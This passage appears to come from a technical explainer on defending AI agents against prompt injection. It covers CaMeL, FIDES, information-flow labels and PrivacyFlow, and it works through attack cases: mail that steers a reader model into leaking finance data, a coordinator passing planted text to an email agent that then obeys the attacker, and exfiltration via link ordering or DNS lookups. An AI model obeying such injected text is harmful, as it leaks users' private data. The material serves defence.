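CaMeL, short for Capabilities for Machine Learning, uses two models. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). The planning model sees only Alice's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. A second model reads untrusted text, but it can't call any tools. For "Reply to Bob's latest mail", the program might be:

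```
mail  = latest_mail(sender="Bob")
topic = reader("What does Bob want to know?", mail)
facts = search_mail(topic)
reply = reader("Write a reply", mail, facts)
send_mail(to="Bob", body=reply)
```

Here `reader` is the second model. Ordinary software, called the interpreter, runs the program line by line. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that the interpreter tags each value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks a policy before each tool call. An instruction hidden in Bob's mail can reach `reader`, but it can only change the value of a variable such as `topic`. It can't add a line that forwards the mailbox to a new address.

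CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, the set of simulated tasks from the banking study, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without it. Part of the gap comes from requests that depend on what a message says. If Alice says, "Do whatever the mail from facilities asks," nobody can write the program before reading the mail. CaMeL also needs someone to write its policies.

FIDES, a Microsoft system presented in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa et al., 2025), keeps the usual loop, in which one model plans a step at a time. It gives data a confidentiality label, which records who may see it, and an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted source has influenced it. According to the survey *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026), FIDES tracks both labels through the whole loop. The software can hold a tool's result in a variable that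 the model doesn't see. If the model has to read the result, the label on its context becomes more restrictive, and the software blocks any later tool call that the label doesn't allow. An assistant built this way could read the mail from facilities and book a room, if the firm treats booking as harmless, but it couldn't then send Alice's files to an address in that mail.

Later designs try to recover lost tasks or protect routes that CaMeL leaves open. *Language-Based Agent Control* lets a model keep calling tools after it has read untrusted text, as long as the labels permit each call. CaMeL checks its policies only when a call comes up, so a program could send one email and then fail at the next. *CaMeLoT* also checks the whole program before it runs. The survey also describes SPIDES, which labels parts of a web page and checks the labels when the agent types or clicks.

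Injected instructions can still take data out when agents work in teams, even with CaMeL in place. In an example from *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026), an attacker plants instructions in a database. One agent reads them and reports to a coordinating agent, and CaMeL keeps them from changing what either agent does. The coordinator then passes the text to an agent that sends email. That agent's planning model treats messages from the coordinator as instructions, so it obeys the attacker and sends out private data. The survey describes a remedy called multi-CaMeL, in which agents pass trusted instructions and data from tools through separate channels.

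### Does a fixed plan stop the reply about 7 May?

The Microsoft researchers who devised that example argue that fixing an agent's plan in advance would not stop the attack. The five-line program above shows why. Bob's hidden line can make the reading model set `topic` to "Project X revenue", so the search fetches the finance director's message. The reading model then writes a reply that suggests 7 May. The program still runs the same five steps in the same order, with the recipient Alice chose. The attack works because it changes only the data passed between the tools, which the plan does not fix.

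Labelling values with their permitted readers stops this leak if the finance director's message has the right label and the interpreter passes the restriction on to `reply`. The last line then fails because Bob isn't a permitted reader. So the objection applies to designs that only fix the plan in advance, but not to CaMeL with a policy that checks recipients.

Recipient labels depend on correct ACLs and recorded sources, as participant-aware access control does, and Alice can still approve a reply that the software has refused to send. They would also miss leaks of these kinds:

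- **The secret decides which step runs.** Suppose a program sends "Can we meet in the morning?" if revenue is above $5 million and "Can we meet in the afternoon?" if not. The planning model wrote both sentences without seeing the figure, so neither has a restriction. The software has to apply the label of the condition to everything that depends on it. Even then, Bob may learn something if a reply that he expected never comes.
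- **The data leaves by an unchecked route.** A domain lookup from a code sandbox never reaches the check on outgoing mail. Bhattarai and Vu limit their own guarantee to tools that pass through the check and channels that have labels.

The fixed plan is still useful alongside the labels. Bob can exploit a choice already in the program but can't add one, so he has much less to exploit if no step in the plan depends on private data.

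### Closing the way out

Firms that can't rebuild their agents around labels can use simpler defences, such as restricting where the agent can send data or removing one of the three conditions that a theft requires.

| Measure | What can still go wrong | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Load images and open links only at approved addresses | An approved service may pass data on, as in EchoLeak | Missing pictures and sources; a list to maintain |
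| Open only addresses the agent received, unaltered | The order of addresses can spell out text, as in ZombieAgent | Searches that need a new address fail |
| Give the agent no private data | Little, as far as privacy goes | It can't use the user's mail, files or accounts |
| Let it read nothing that an outsider can write | A dishonest colleague, or a shared file with planted instructions | It can't handle incoming mail or the web |
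| Give it no way to send or publish | The user may pass on a disguised figure by hand | The user has to do all the sending |
| Ask the user before each send | The user may approve out of habit or miss a disguised figure | The user's time; no unattended work |

Blocking automatic images is the easiest of these defences, and it removes the route that needs no click. I can't see a good reason for a mail assistant to load a picture from an unfamiliar address. Links are harder to block, because people want to check an assistant's sources. The software could show the full address as text and leave the user to open it, but this stops a disguised link, like the one in Slack AI's fake error message, only if the user reads the address. A block on web requests must also cover domain lookups.

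An agent doesn't have to give up a condition permanently. Alice could research a supplier on the web in one session, with no access to her accounts, and write to the supplier from her mailbox in another. But if she pastes the results of the first session into the second, any planted instructions come along. A stricter rule would stop an agent from sending anything once it has read outside text. That suits a coding agent that seldom leaves the firm's own files, but a mail assistant could no longer send anything after the first message it opened.

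Delegated access doesn't remove any of the three conditions, but it limits a successful attack to the data of the person whose agent the attacker fooled.

### Asking before sending

Asking users to confirm an action works best when the danger is visible. Alice would notice an email to a stranger with 50 attachments. In Yan's study, people who had to approve every action let through 40% of the excessive ones, so asking more often isn't much of a defence.

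Labels can reduce how often the assistant asks for approval. Suppose Alice's assistant sends 30 messages a day, and three of them draw on a source that a recipient isn't allowed to read. The software could send the other 27 without asking and hold those three, naming the restricted source each time.

That still leaves facts with no record of who may read them, such as a friend's separation. Before the agent acts, PrivacyFlow uses a model to assess where each of these facts came from, what the recipient already knows and what they could infer. The model then shortens the message, blocks it or asks the user.

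Staab and colleagues tested PrivacyFlow on 986 sequences of about six everyday tasks each. Without it, agents based on six models avoided leaks in 68.1% to 89.5% of individual tasks, but in only 13.0% to 52.9% of whole sequences. This is because the risk of a leak accumulates over tasks, as it does over repeated attacks. An agent that avoids leaks in 89.5% of tasks would get through six independent tasks without a leak only about 51% of the time. PrivacyFlow raised the share of sequences without a leak by 22 to 55 percentage points, while a plain instruction to protect privacy changed the share of individual tasks without a leak by at most 3.2 points. When PrivacyFlow could ask the user in doubtful cases, it completed more of the permitted tasks, but the user had more decisions to make.

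PrivacyFlow's main tests included no attempts to trick the agent. A model has to read Bob's mail to reason about it, so Bob can try to mislead that model too, and PrivacyFlow can't replace a check in ordinary code. It is better suited to flagging messages that the labels allow but Alice should review before they are sent.
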